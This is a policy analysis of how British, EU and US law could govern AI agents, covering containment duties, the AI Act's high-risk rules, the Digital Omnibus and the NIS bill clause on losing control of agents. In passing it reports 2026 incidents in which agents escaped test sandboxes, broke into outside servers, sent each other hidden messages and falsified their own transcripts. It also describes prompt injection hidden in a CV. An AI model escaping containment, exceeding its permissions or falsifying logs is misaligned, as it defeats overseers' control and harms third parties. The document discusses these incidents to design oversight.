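The Commons business committee lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use among its ten gaps, and its report calls for "enforceable containment". Britain currently has no such controls. Westminster Brief reports that when an MP called the reliance on voluntary commitments insufficient, a minister replied that existing regulations apply to AI systems "at the point of use", which leaves out most of what happens during training and testing.

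The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and is meant to lead to an international standard. It calls for developers to keep development environments separate, with technical controls and no more access than the work requires. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what the government had discussed with developers about stopping AI systems from bypassing containment. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack.

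The main criminal law is the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament wrote with human hackers in mind. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to do something with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers acts that impair a computer. Recklessness about the damage is enough for this offence, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. An agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors must find a human who had the required knowledge.

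Whether the act applies therefore depends on what the developer's staff did and knew. An engineer who orders an agent to break into a stranger's server commits an offence. An engineer who learns that agents are inside a stranger's server and launches more of them on the same task might also commit one, because a jury could infer both knowledge and intent. An engineer who sets up a sandbox badly and has no idea that agents are getting out commits no offence under either section, however careless the work was. Prosecuting the company instead would not usually avoid the problem, because prosecutors would generally have to attribute a senior person's guilty knowledge to the company.

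The agents' own reasoning is unlikely to prove that their owner knew the access was unauthorised. One agent at Hugging Face wrote that its action was "arguably unauthorized", but English law has no established rule that treats a program's text as its owner's knowledge. Distance is less of an obstacle to prosecution, because the act also covers attacks from abroad on computers in the UK. The RubyGems packages collected information that was already public from British council websites, so a prosecutor would have struggled to show unauthorised access.

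American and EU hacking laws have a similar weakness because they also mostly target intentional acts. In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that cybersecurity rules generally assume human adversaries and identifiable operators. Criminal trials come only after the damage is done. A law could instead require developers to prevent foreseeable escapes, which would remove the need to prove that someone intended one.

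A British containment law would have limited reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that most companies that develop advanced models have their headquarters in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. The law could cover tests that companies run in Britain, including those of London-based Google DeepMind, but Parliament would find it much harder to enforce rules about a data centre in Texas.

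### What a containment duty could require

Developers already use most of the controls that such a duty would require. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on the same day as the committee's report, describes running models in sandboxes during research, and testing their alignment and monitoring them closely once staff use them internally. The duty would make controls like these compulsory, so a company could not relax them to save time.

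The first requirement would be to limit internet access. An agent in a test would have no outside connection by default, and the developer would have to justify each exception. Exceptions are difficult, because OpenAI's agents needed their package store for their work but also used it to get out of the test environment and to send each other messages. A useful rule would therefore require the developer to treat every permitted connection as a possible way out and every shared service as a possible way for agents to communicate.

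Separate credentials limit the damage once an agent gets past the first barrier. Each agent would have its own account, with access only to what its task requires and a password or key that soon expires. An agent should never work through an employee's account. If an agent misbehaves, the security team can identify it and shut off its access without stopping everyone else's work.

Monitoring and investigation both require logs of what the agents did. The developer would have to store these logs where no agent can change them, and record the agents' actions as well as their written reasoning. Some agents on the Hugging Face message board falsified entries in their own transcripts, so an investigator needs a second record, such as network traffic, to check the transcripts against.

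Human approval works only for a small share of actions. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 agents, each agent takes 100 actions, and one action in a hundred needs approval. Staff would receive 30,000 requests and, at two minutes each, would need 1,000 hours to answer them. Tired reviewers would soon approve almost anything. It makes more sense to reserve approval for steps such as opening a new connection to the internet, obtaining wider permissions or publishing code outside the company.

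A duty should also cover what happens after an alarm, so that staff could not let a test continue, as OpenAI's did in June. It could require the company to pause the agents concerned until someone has found the cause, and give on-call staff the authority to pause them without asking the managers who want the results.

The law would also have to specify who is responsible when a developer hires an outside tester. A duty that applied only to the developer's own computers would not have covered the Gemini case, in which the security firm Irregular ran the tests. The law would cover both parties if it made the developer responsible for checking the tester's environment and the tester responsible for running it properly.

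### How a regulator could check

A regulator could first review the developer's map of the test network, its list of permitted connections and the names of the people who can approve changes. These documents describe what the company intended to build, so inspectors would also have to examine the actual settings and test them. They could check whether the sandbox blocks unapproved connections by running a harmless program inside it that tries to contact a server the regulator controls.

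Inspectors could also compare a sample of the agents' logs with the network records, and run drills that use a false alarm to time how long staff take to stop the agents. They would need to repeat these checks after major changes and before a developer tests a much more capable model, because a sandbox that contained the last model might not contain the next one. Passing an inspection would show only that the sandbox blocked the escape routes the inspectors tried.

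This work takes skilled staff. When the EU's code came out in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its security chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. In their statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited Britain's AISI as an example of how a government can recruit such people. AISI has no right to enter a company's sandbox, although it has the expertise to inspect one. Evaluators who already work inside the companies could do some of the checking if they could report a serious weakness to a regulator without the company's permission.

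Developers have reasonable objections to detailed rules. Strict isolation makes some experiments slower and less realistic, and a web-browsing agent is hard to test thoroughly without the web. A fixed checklist would also quickly become outdated. One written before May 2026 might well have listed a shared package store as a safe alternative to internet access.

A broader duty would avoid some of these problems. The law could require developers to take state-of-the-art measures to keep agents out of systems they have no permission to use, and leave the technical details to guidance that a regulator can update. Smaller developers would be less certain about what to build, but they could follow the guidance. A company with a better method could use that instead if it showed inspectors that it worked.

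## Rules for high-risk AI systems

Under EU law, an agent that is put on sale and meant for one of a list of sensitive uses is a "high-risk AI system", subject to detailed duties on testing, record-keeping, human supervision and security. None of these duties applies yet, because in July 2026, days before most of them were due to start, the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Colorado repealed the closest American equivalent before it took effect, and a narrower replacement starts in January 2027. The UK has no high-risk category and leaves the matter to each sector's regulators.

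### The eight fields of Annex III

Annex III of the AI Act names eight fields in which AI can seriously harm people's safety or rights, and lists the high-risk uses within each.

| Field | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising people at a distance |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital networks |
| Education | Deciding admissions, marking work, detecting cheating |
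| Employment | Filtering job applications, allocating work according to behaviour |
| Essential services | Deciding on benefits, scoring credit, pricing health insurance |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence |
| Migration and borders | Helping to examine visa and asylum applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing how people vote |

The list is exhaustive, so a system is not high-risk just because it is used in one of these fields. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an accounting firm that uses an AI system to look for money laundering. The system is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading because the firm is meeting its own legal obligations rather than acting for the police. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without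 proposing a new law.

Most of the eight fields protect people whom a system assesses. The security risks of agents fall mainly under critical infrastructure, where coverage is narrow. An agent that balances an electricity grid could well be a safety component. The Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so an agent that only looks for intruders on the grid company's network probably isn't one, even if it holds passwords to half the company's machines.

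### Agents inside regulated products

A system can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. An agent that adjusts the dose from a hospital's infusion pump would probably qualify, but one that orders spare parts for the pump would not.

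The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The regulation also removed machinery, including industrial robots, from the products directly subject to the Act's high-risk duties. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the separate law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028.

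### Exemptions that agents will rarely get

A provider can exempt an Annex III system that does not materially influence a decision. Under Article 6(3), the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files into folders
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
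- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing documents

A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like people's performance, reliability or behaviour. The provider itself assesses whether its system is exempt, and must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database.

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. As the European Commission points out in its draft, human oversight is one of the duties on high-risk systems, so it can hardly exempt a system from those duties. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

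If several components of an agentic system work together towards a high-risk purpose, the draft requires the provider to classify them as one system, even if some would be exempt on their own. This stops a company from dividing a hiring agent into a "document reader", a "note taker" and a "calendar assistant" and claiming an exemption for each. But the draft is inconsistent about how widely the rule applies. One paragraph applies it to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, while another can be read as denying the exemption to any component of an agentic system. The narrower reading makes more sense, because an agent that only books meeting rooms for a court does not affect trials.

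Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts. The Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### When a user changes what an agent is for

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions, contracts and advertising. This suits a program that does one job, but a general-purpose agent's tasks depend on its user, who may ask it to tidy a spreadsheet and then to rank job applicants.

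The Commission's draft puts the first responsibility on the provider. If a company presents its agent as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the intended purpose and the agent is high-risk from the start. Ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising shows the agent performing one, such as sorting CVs.

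Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. If a manager asks an agent to rank 200 CVs, even though the provider has clearly excluded such uses everywhere, the manager's employer could therefore become the legal provider of software whose inner workings it has never seen. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) explains that an employer that builds its own agent to sift CVs can also become the provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, in which it will need to settle whether one typed instruction is enough to change a system's intended purpose.

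The employer would then need technical information that only the original provider has. Article 25 normally obliges that provider to hand over documentation, explain known failures and give technical access for testing. However, it exempts a provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk, and this same exclusion shifts the duties to the employer. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires suppliers to a high-risk provider to agree in writing on the information they will share, but a company that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign. In practice, an employer that wanted to comply would have to stop its staff from using the agent in this way.

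### The main duties applied to an agent

Providers of high-risk systems also have to control the quality of their data, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. They certify their own compliance for almost all Annex III systems. Of these, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, so a hiring agent can go on sale without an outside examination. The Digital Omnibus added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act, apparently for the first time, but only in a list of codes that describe what outside assessors are qualified to examine.

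**Risk management (Article 9).** The provider must identify and reduce the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use. It must also consider foreseeable misuse and test the system against metrics chosen beforehand. Testing is fairly easy for a program that always performs the same task, such as scoring CVs. It is harder for an agent, because an agent chooses its own steps and tools and nobody can list everything it might do.

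After the incidents of 2026, a provider could hardly call unauthorised access to other people's computers unforeseeable. But Article 9 may not cover every kind of harm that such access causes. A hiring agent that broke into a recruitment site to fetch profiles would affect the privacy of the people in them, which is a fundamental right. If the agent instead broke into a library of software code that contained no personal data, the provider could argue that Article 9 did not cover the risk.

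**Logging (Article 12).** The system must record events automatically throughout its life, and the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough for the Medicare portal breach, which OpenAI's security team had recorded within eight weeks. But Article 12 lets most providers decide which events to record. A useful log for an agent would show each use of a tool, the permission behind it and the result. Article 12 also does not expressly require the provider to prevent the agent from accessing the log. Many of an agent's actions take place on other organisations' servers, and the provider does not hold those records.

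**Human oversight (Article 14).** The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware that they may trust it too readily, override it and stop it. The Act was evidently written for slower systems that make a recommendation and wait for a person to respond.

An agent can rank 3,000 job applications and email every applicant within about an hour. A recruiter who spent three minutes on each application would need 150 hours, about four working weeks, to check the ranking. A stop button is of little use after the agent has sent the rejections.

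Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, not approval of every step. A provider could separate reading from acting by letting the agent rank applicants freely but holding its emails for two days. The recruiter could then check the 100 highest-ranked applicants and a random 200 of the others, which would take 15 hours. Sampling would reveal a widespread error but probably miss a rare one.

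**Accuracy and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions. For an agent, the accuracy of single steps can be misleading. If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that a task of n steps contains no error is:

p^n

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify whether a provider should declare an agent's accuracy per step or its success rate on whole tasks. The success rate would be more useful to a buyer. If errors are independent, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has about a 60% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. Its actual success rate may be higher, because agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes.

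The system must also withstand outsiders who try to alter its behaviour, such as a job applicant who hides the instruction "rank this candidate first" in white text on a CV. No provider can promise complete resistance, as CAISI's hijacking experiments showed. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of security, and providers are still waiting for the European standard that would define that level in technical terms. Under the Omnibus, a system can also meet the requirement by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices.

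Article 15 mainly protects an agent from outsiders and does much less to stop the agent from harming them, which was the problem at RubyGems and Hugging Face.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties were due to apply. The Commission had wanted to link their start to the readiness of standards and other support. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. The duties will now begin on dates that companies know in advance, even if the standards are late again.

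| Rule | Earlier date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| First eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |

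The Omnibus gives three practical reasons: standards were late, several countries had not set up their supervisory authorities, and companies would have faced higher costs than lawmakers had expected. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament research note. By late October 2026 they had finished one, on quality management. A company can comply without a standard, but it then has to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or security means, and a regulator may disagree.

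The delay did not fix the problems with the duties themselves. The Omnibus amended more than 30 articles of the Act, but not Articles 9, 12, 14 or 15. Lawmakers were amending the Act during the same months that agents were breaking into other organisations' systems, though most of the break-ins became public only after the final votes in June.

Supporters of the delay could argue that detailed rules for agents belong in standards and guidelines, which are easier to update. This is reasonable for oversight and logging, where the wording is loose enough for the Commission to ask that agents' emails be delayed or their logs protected. The argument is weaker for the exemption in Article 25 and the limited kinds of harm in Article 9, which only lawmakers can change.

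A transitional rule weakens the duties further. A high-risk system that is on the EU market before the duties start to apply to it does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. The rule covers a whole type and model, so if a company sells one copy of a hiring agent in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design without meeting the duties. This gives companies a reason to launch early. The advantage may not last long for agents, whose makers often replace the underlying AI model within months, but the Omnibus does not specify whether a new AI model counts as a significant change. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 in any case.

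The AI Office could already supervise an agent whose provider also built the underlying model. The Omnibus extended this power to agents whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, but left high-risk systems in critical infrastructure to national authorities. The AI Office would therefore supervise a hiring agent from OpenAI, while a national authority would supervise a start-up's hiring agent built on the same model.

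### State laws on consequential decisions

Colorado came closest to copying the EU. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems in fields such as employment, housing and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original was due to start.

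Colorado's new law covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It drops the requirement to assess a system's impact and, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the duty to prevent discrimination. People who receive an unfavourable decision can correct wrong information about themselves and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that individuals cannot sue under it and that many of the organisations most likely to use such technology are exempt.

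Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU's agreement to delay its own AI rules and the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws among the signs of the concern about overregulation that led Colorado to replace its act.

The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but enforcement could start much later. The AI company xAI has challenged Colorado's law in court. According to LawFuel, a court stay prevents enforcement of both the old act and the new one until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI will not file that request until the attorney general has finished the detailed rules, and will then have 28 days to file. LawFuel still advises companies to assume that the January date will hold.

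Other laws are narrower or regulate the same decisions differently. New York City has required yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups and required them to tell applicants about its use. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will require many businesses to give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions and, with exceptions, to let people opt out. These laws aim at fairness and openness, and none sets cybersecurity requirements for agents comparable to those in Article 15.

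### Federal regulators by sector

US federal agencies cover many of the same fields as Annex III through older laws that apply whether or not a company uses AI. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many AI medical devices before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order the recall of a car with dangerous software. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves mandatory cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage electricity grid, so an agent with access to grid controls already operates under binding security rules. Lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the laws against discrimination at work.

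This patchwork regulates physical safety more strongly than automated decisions about people. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. Bias in agents that screen job applicants usually takes this form, since few employers would instruct an agent to reject women. Applicants can still bring such cases themselves.

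### The British sector approach and the AI Growth Lab

In Britain, too, the regulator depends on the job an agent does. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers AI in medical devices, and Ofgem covers energy companies. A hiring agent is mainly a matter for the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. None of these bodies has a list of high-risk AI uses. An agent that does many kinds of work may have several regulators, or none that considers it its responsibility.

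The government's main new idea is the AI Growth Lab, a regulatory sandbox in which a company offers a product to real customers under supervision while a regulator suspends or changes some of the rules that hinder it. Developers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computer for testing agents. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence that closed in January 2026, proposed regulatory sandboxes across the economy. The government's examples came from planning, clinical care and robotics, according to *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment*, a response by the trade association techUK.

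A trial would temporarily change a specific rule, with safeguards and monitoring. If it went well, ministers could make the change permanent through secondary legislation, which Parliament examines less closely than a full act. The government was considering either one central Lab or several run by individual regulators, according to RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*.

The Lab has no power to suspend statutory rules until Parliament grants it. The government told the House of Lords on 26 March 2026 that it intended to bring forward legislation (Westminster Brief, *AI Growth Lab*). In a written answer in June, Narayan, the AI minister, still described what the Lab "would" do (UK Parliament, 2026). Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology website, reported that an advisory version started on 9 June with a pilot in legal services, and that the government was aiming for the statutory version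 in the last quarter of the year.

Regulators could learn a good deal from the Lab about how agents behave in real-world use. But its purpose is to remove obstacles that existing rules create for products, and it would create no duties for the many agents outside it. The EU is also setting up regulatory sandboxes. The Omnibus gave each member state until 2 August 2027 to have at least one, a year longer than before.

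### One hiring agent in three places

Suppose a retailer buys a hiring agent to recruit supervisors for warehouses in Lyon, Denver and Leeds, and connects the agent to the company's email and calendar. The agent reads the applications, looks up applicants' professional profiles online, ranks everyone, invites the top 100 to an interview and rejects the rest. It also answers applicants' questions by email and telephone.

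In Lyon, the agent is clearly high-risk. The European Commission lists ranking applicants as an example of high-risk use in recruitment, even if a recruiter can overrule the result. Scheduling interviews and acknowledging applications are exempt on their own, but this agent also decides whom to invite. Even if it did not, the exemptions would not apply, because it profiles people. According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a foreign company that assesses candidates based in the EU may fall under the Act, so the retailer cannot count on avoiding it by running the agent from Denver.

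| Warehouse | Binding in early December 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | Applicants must know that they are dealing with AI; no emotion recognition in interviews; limits on fully automated decisions; security of personal data; equality law | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027, unless the agent was on sale earlier and its design has not changed significantly |
| Denver | Federal and state discrimination law; consent for calls with an AI voice | Colorado's notice, correction and review rights from 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
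| Leeds | Equality law; safeguards for fully automated decisions; security of personal data | No further duties enacted |

The duty to tell applicants that they are dealing with AI is the newest of these. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission has published guidelines on it (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). The agent's provider has to build the notice in, unless it is obvious from the situation that applicants are dealing with AI.

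European data protection law already restricts the automatic rejections. In Lyon, the retailer can let software alone make such an important decision only in limited cases, such as when the applicant explicitly consents. British law has been more permissive since February 2026. In Leeds, the retailer can generally let the agent decide, as long as the retailer tells applicants about the decision, lets them challenge it and gives them access to a person who can change it. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

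Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in a CV that makes the agent email the other applicants' files to a stranger. From December 2027, Article 15 will require the provider to build in protection against this kind of attack. Until then, much of the protection in Lyon and Leeds comes from data protection law, which requires the retailer to keep personal data appropriately secure whatever software it uses. Colorado's new law is about the fairness of decisions and would not help, although an older state law requires reasonable security for certain identifiers, such as social security numbers. In all three places, the simplest precaution is to give the part of the agent that reads CVs no permission to send email.

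## Duties of organisations that run agents

A hospital, water company or bank that runs an agent decides which accounts it can use, what equipment it can control and how often a person checks on it. Most of the security duties on these decisions come from laws that cover any software. In the EU, the NIS2 Directive imposes fairly detailed duties on operators in many sectors. British law is vaguer, but Parliament is close to passing a clause about losing control of an agent. The United States has done a lot of technical work on agent security, but most of it is voluntary for private companies.

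### The British clause on losing control of an agent

Since 2018, the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations have required British operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect their computer systems. The regulations cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. If a water company uses an agent that monitors pipe pressure for signs of a burst and can close valves, the company must already manage the risks the agent creates, but the regulations do not specify how.

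The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would update these rules. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment about AI on 19 October 2026. The House of Lords added the clause on AI agents a week later, at the Bill's report stage. Loss of oversight or control of an agent triggers the clause. Loss of oversight could mean that staff no longer know what the agent is doing, and loss of control could mean that they know but cannot correct or stop it. Neither requires an attacker, so the clause could cover an agent that exceeds its instructions without anyone prompting it, as most of the agents in the 2026 incidents did.

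The clause leaves its definitions to later regulations, which will largely determine how demanding it is. If a company's agents did 10,000 tasks a day and misbehaved as often as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's simulation of coding work, the company would have about six of the more serious events daily. If each one counted as a loss of control, regulators would receive many reports of minor cases. If only a complete failure to shut an agent down counted, the clause might not cover an agent that broke into another company's server but stopped when told to. The regulations will also have to specify whether the clause covers an agent hijacked by an outsider, who may control it even though the operator no longer does.

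The measures in the government's factsheet *Agentic AI resilience measures* are therefore still plans, and ministers intend to consult industry on the regulations. Two weeks before the Lords vote, Narayan gave Parliament three examples of what the government wanted to achieve:

- Organisations would identify and report near misses. If the water company's agent tried to close the wrong valve and a safety lock prevented it, for instance, others could learn from the event.
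- The government would reduce AI-driven risk across organisations. This matters because many operators may rent the same model and suffer the same fault at once.
- Investigators would establish how AI incidents happened and share the lessons.

Near misses are perhaps the most useful of the three, because operators have little reason under their existing duties to tell anyone about a failure that their safeguards caught.

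### Who would have to comply

The clause applies to "regulated persons", mainly the organisations that the wider cybersecurity regime covers. The Bill adds several kinds of organisation to that regime. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a copy of the Lords debate of 14 July, mentions data centres above a certain size, companies that manage large flows of electricity to and from smart appliances, and large and medium-sized managed service providers. A managed service provider runs or protects other companies' computers, often with extensive access to them. An agent that a provider uses could therefore damage hundreds of customers through the provider's existing permissions.

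Ordinary retailers and most food companies would not be regulated persons, however many agents they ran. MPs questioned the omission of the food sector, and Narayan wrote to them in July to explain it, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Banks fall outside the regime too, but their financial regulators already require them to keep important services running through disruptions.

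Regulators could also designate "critical suppliers" to these organisations. Under the Bill as introduced, they could designate a supplier only if it provides goods or services directly to a regulated organisation and relies on computer systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must also be able to disrupt essential services, with a significant effect on the economy or society. A developer whose model runs the water company's agent over the internet could meet these conditions if the company would struggle without the model.

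In an opinion piece for the magazine UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) warned that the developer of a downloadable model could also become a critical supplier. That seems less likely under the original test, because a copy on the water company's own computers keeps working even if the developer's systems fail, and the developer may not know that the company uses it.

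### Inspections, penalties and the argument over scrutiny

According to Smith, the clause would give ministers wide freedom to inspect AI companies and examine their products. Ministers could also order developers to run their own tests and penalise any that refused. These powers go beyond checking how a hospital or utility uses its agents, and they could apply to developers abroad.

Regulators can currently fine an organisation up to £17 million for breaking the NIS rules, according to *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Foot Anstey. For serious breaches, the Bill as introduced would raise the maximum to 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

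Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and that regulation already delays access to them. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had released 7% of models later in the UK than in the US, or not released them in the UK at all. The EU figure was higher, at 11%, which fits the argument. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so the British delays must have had other causes, perhaps including data protection rules or commercial choices. The figures don't show how much more delay a clause aimed largely at essential services would cause.

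The complaint about scrutiny is stronger. The Bill had passed all its main Commons stages by 16 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, so MPs did not consider the clause during those stages. Smith expected the Lords debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. MPs got another chance on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords amendments, but debates at that stage are usually short. Ministers will also write the most important definitions in regulations, which Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend.

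The Bill was not yet law in early December. The Lords were due to consider the Commons' amendments on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both houses must agree on the text before the Bill can receive royal assent. Even then, duties specific to agents would have to wait for the consultation and regulations.

### Four British regulators on responsibility

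On 30 October, the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) said in a joint statement that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. The four are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom.

The statement creates no new duties, but it shows how these regulators will respond if companies blame their agents. If an agent sends customers' files to a stranger, its operator can't avoid data protection duties by arguing that the agent chose to send them. Who ultimately pays for the harm is a separate question that depends partly on the operator's contract with the supplier.

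The regulators had been moving towards this position since the spring. In guidance of 9 March, the CMA expects people to review agents' work regularly, including prices, marketing and refunds, and businesses to correct an agent's workflow promptly if it breaks consumer law, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*. At the end of March, the four regulators published the DRCF discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI*. It gives the example of a retail assistant that could concern all four at once, as Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) points out.

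Their approach covers the retailers and other ordinary firms that the clause leaves out. But the energy, water and health regulators are not members of the forum, so the statement does not commit them to anything. It also leaves operators answerable for systems that their suppliers understand much better, a practical problem that Parliament's human rights committee had identified.

### How NIS2 applies to an operator's agents

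The EU's NIS2 Directive covers 18 sectors, including energy, health, drinking water, food, public administration and parts of manufacturing. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff, and to some smaller ones. It takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to pass by October 2024. Many were late, so an operator has to check the law in each country where it works. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes the British Bill as narrower than NIS2 and less prescriptive about security measures.

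NIS2 does not mention agents. It defines an incident as an event that compromises data, or the services that computer systems provide, whatever the cause, so an agent that deletes a hospital's records by mistake causes an incident just as an attacker would. Article 21 requires operators to manage risks to their own systems and to limit the effect of incidents on their customers "and on other services". A regulator could argue from the last phrase that an operator must also consider the harm its agents could do to outsiders, though the article is mainly about protecting the operator's own systems.

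For the water company's agent, the most relevant duties in Article 21 would work roughly as follows:

1. Asset management means that the company should know the agent exists, which model it runs on and which systems it can reach. An agent that an engineer has set up without telling anyone would be a failure of this duty.
2. Access control means limiting its permissions. An agent that only has to close valves in an emergency does not need access to customers' bills.
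3. Supply chain security means examining the agent's supplier, including its security practices and any weaknesses specific to it. The company might ask what happens to the agent when the supplier replaces the underlying model overnight.
4. Incident handling and business continuity mean that staff should be able to detect a fault, stop the agent and keep the water flowing without it.
5. The company must also have procedures to assess whether all these measures work.

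The organisation's senior management must approve the measures, oversee them and take cybersecurity training. Under Article 20, national law must allow managers to be held liable if the organisation breaks these rules. This makes it harder for a board to treat an agent as a minor IT purchase.

A 2024 Commission implementing regulation sets more precise rules for digital companies such as cloud providers, online marketplaces and managed service providers. They must grant access according to need and "least privilege", give systems and users unique identities, and keep logs. Banks have similar duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and replaces the corresponding NIS2 duties. DORA also requires banks to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, which would include suppliers of agents.

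These rules are usually written for users who are people or ordinary programs. The implementing regulation, for example, requires companies to link a user's identity to a single person. A digital company can still apply this sensibly to agents by giving each one its own identity and naming an employee responsible for it, but the regulation does not expressly require this.

### What the AI Act adds for deployers

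The AI Act regulates deployers of high-risk systems separately from providers. From December 2027, Article 26 will require an organisation that uses an Annex III system to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The organisation will also have to monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

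The water company may well have these duties, because the Act's preamble gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of safety components in critical infrastructure. The duty to follow the provider's instructions could matter most in practice. If those instructions require a person to confirm each closure of a main valve, the company cannot switch off this step to save time.

Some deployers must also assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The Act exempts critical infrastructure systems, so the water company would not need this assessment for its pressure agent.

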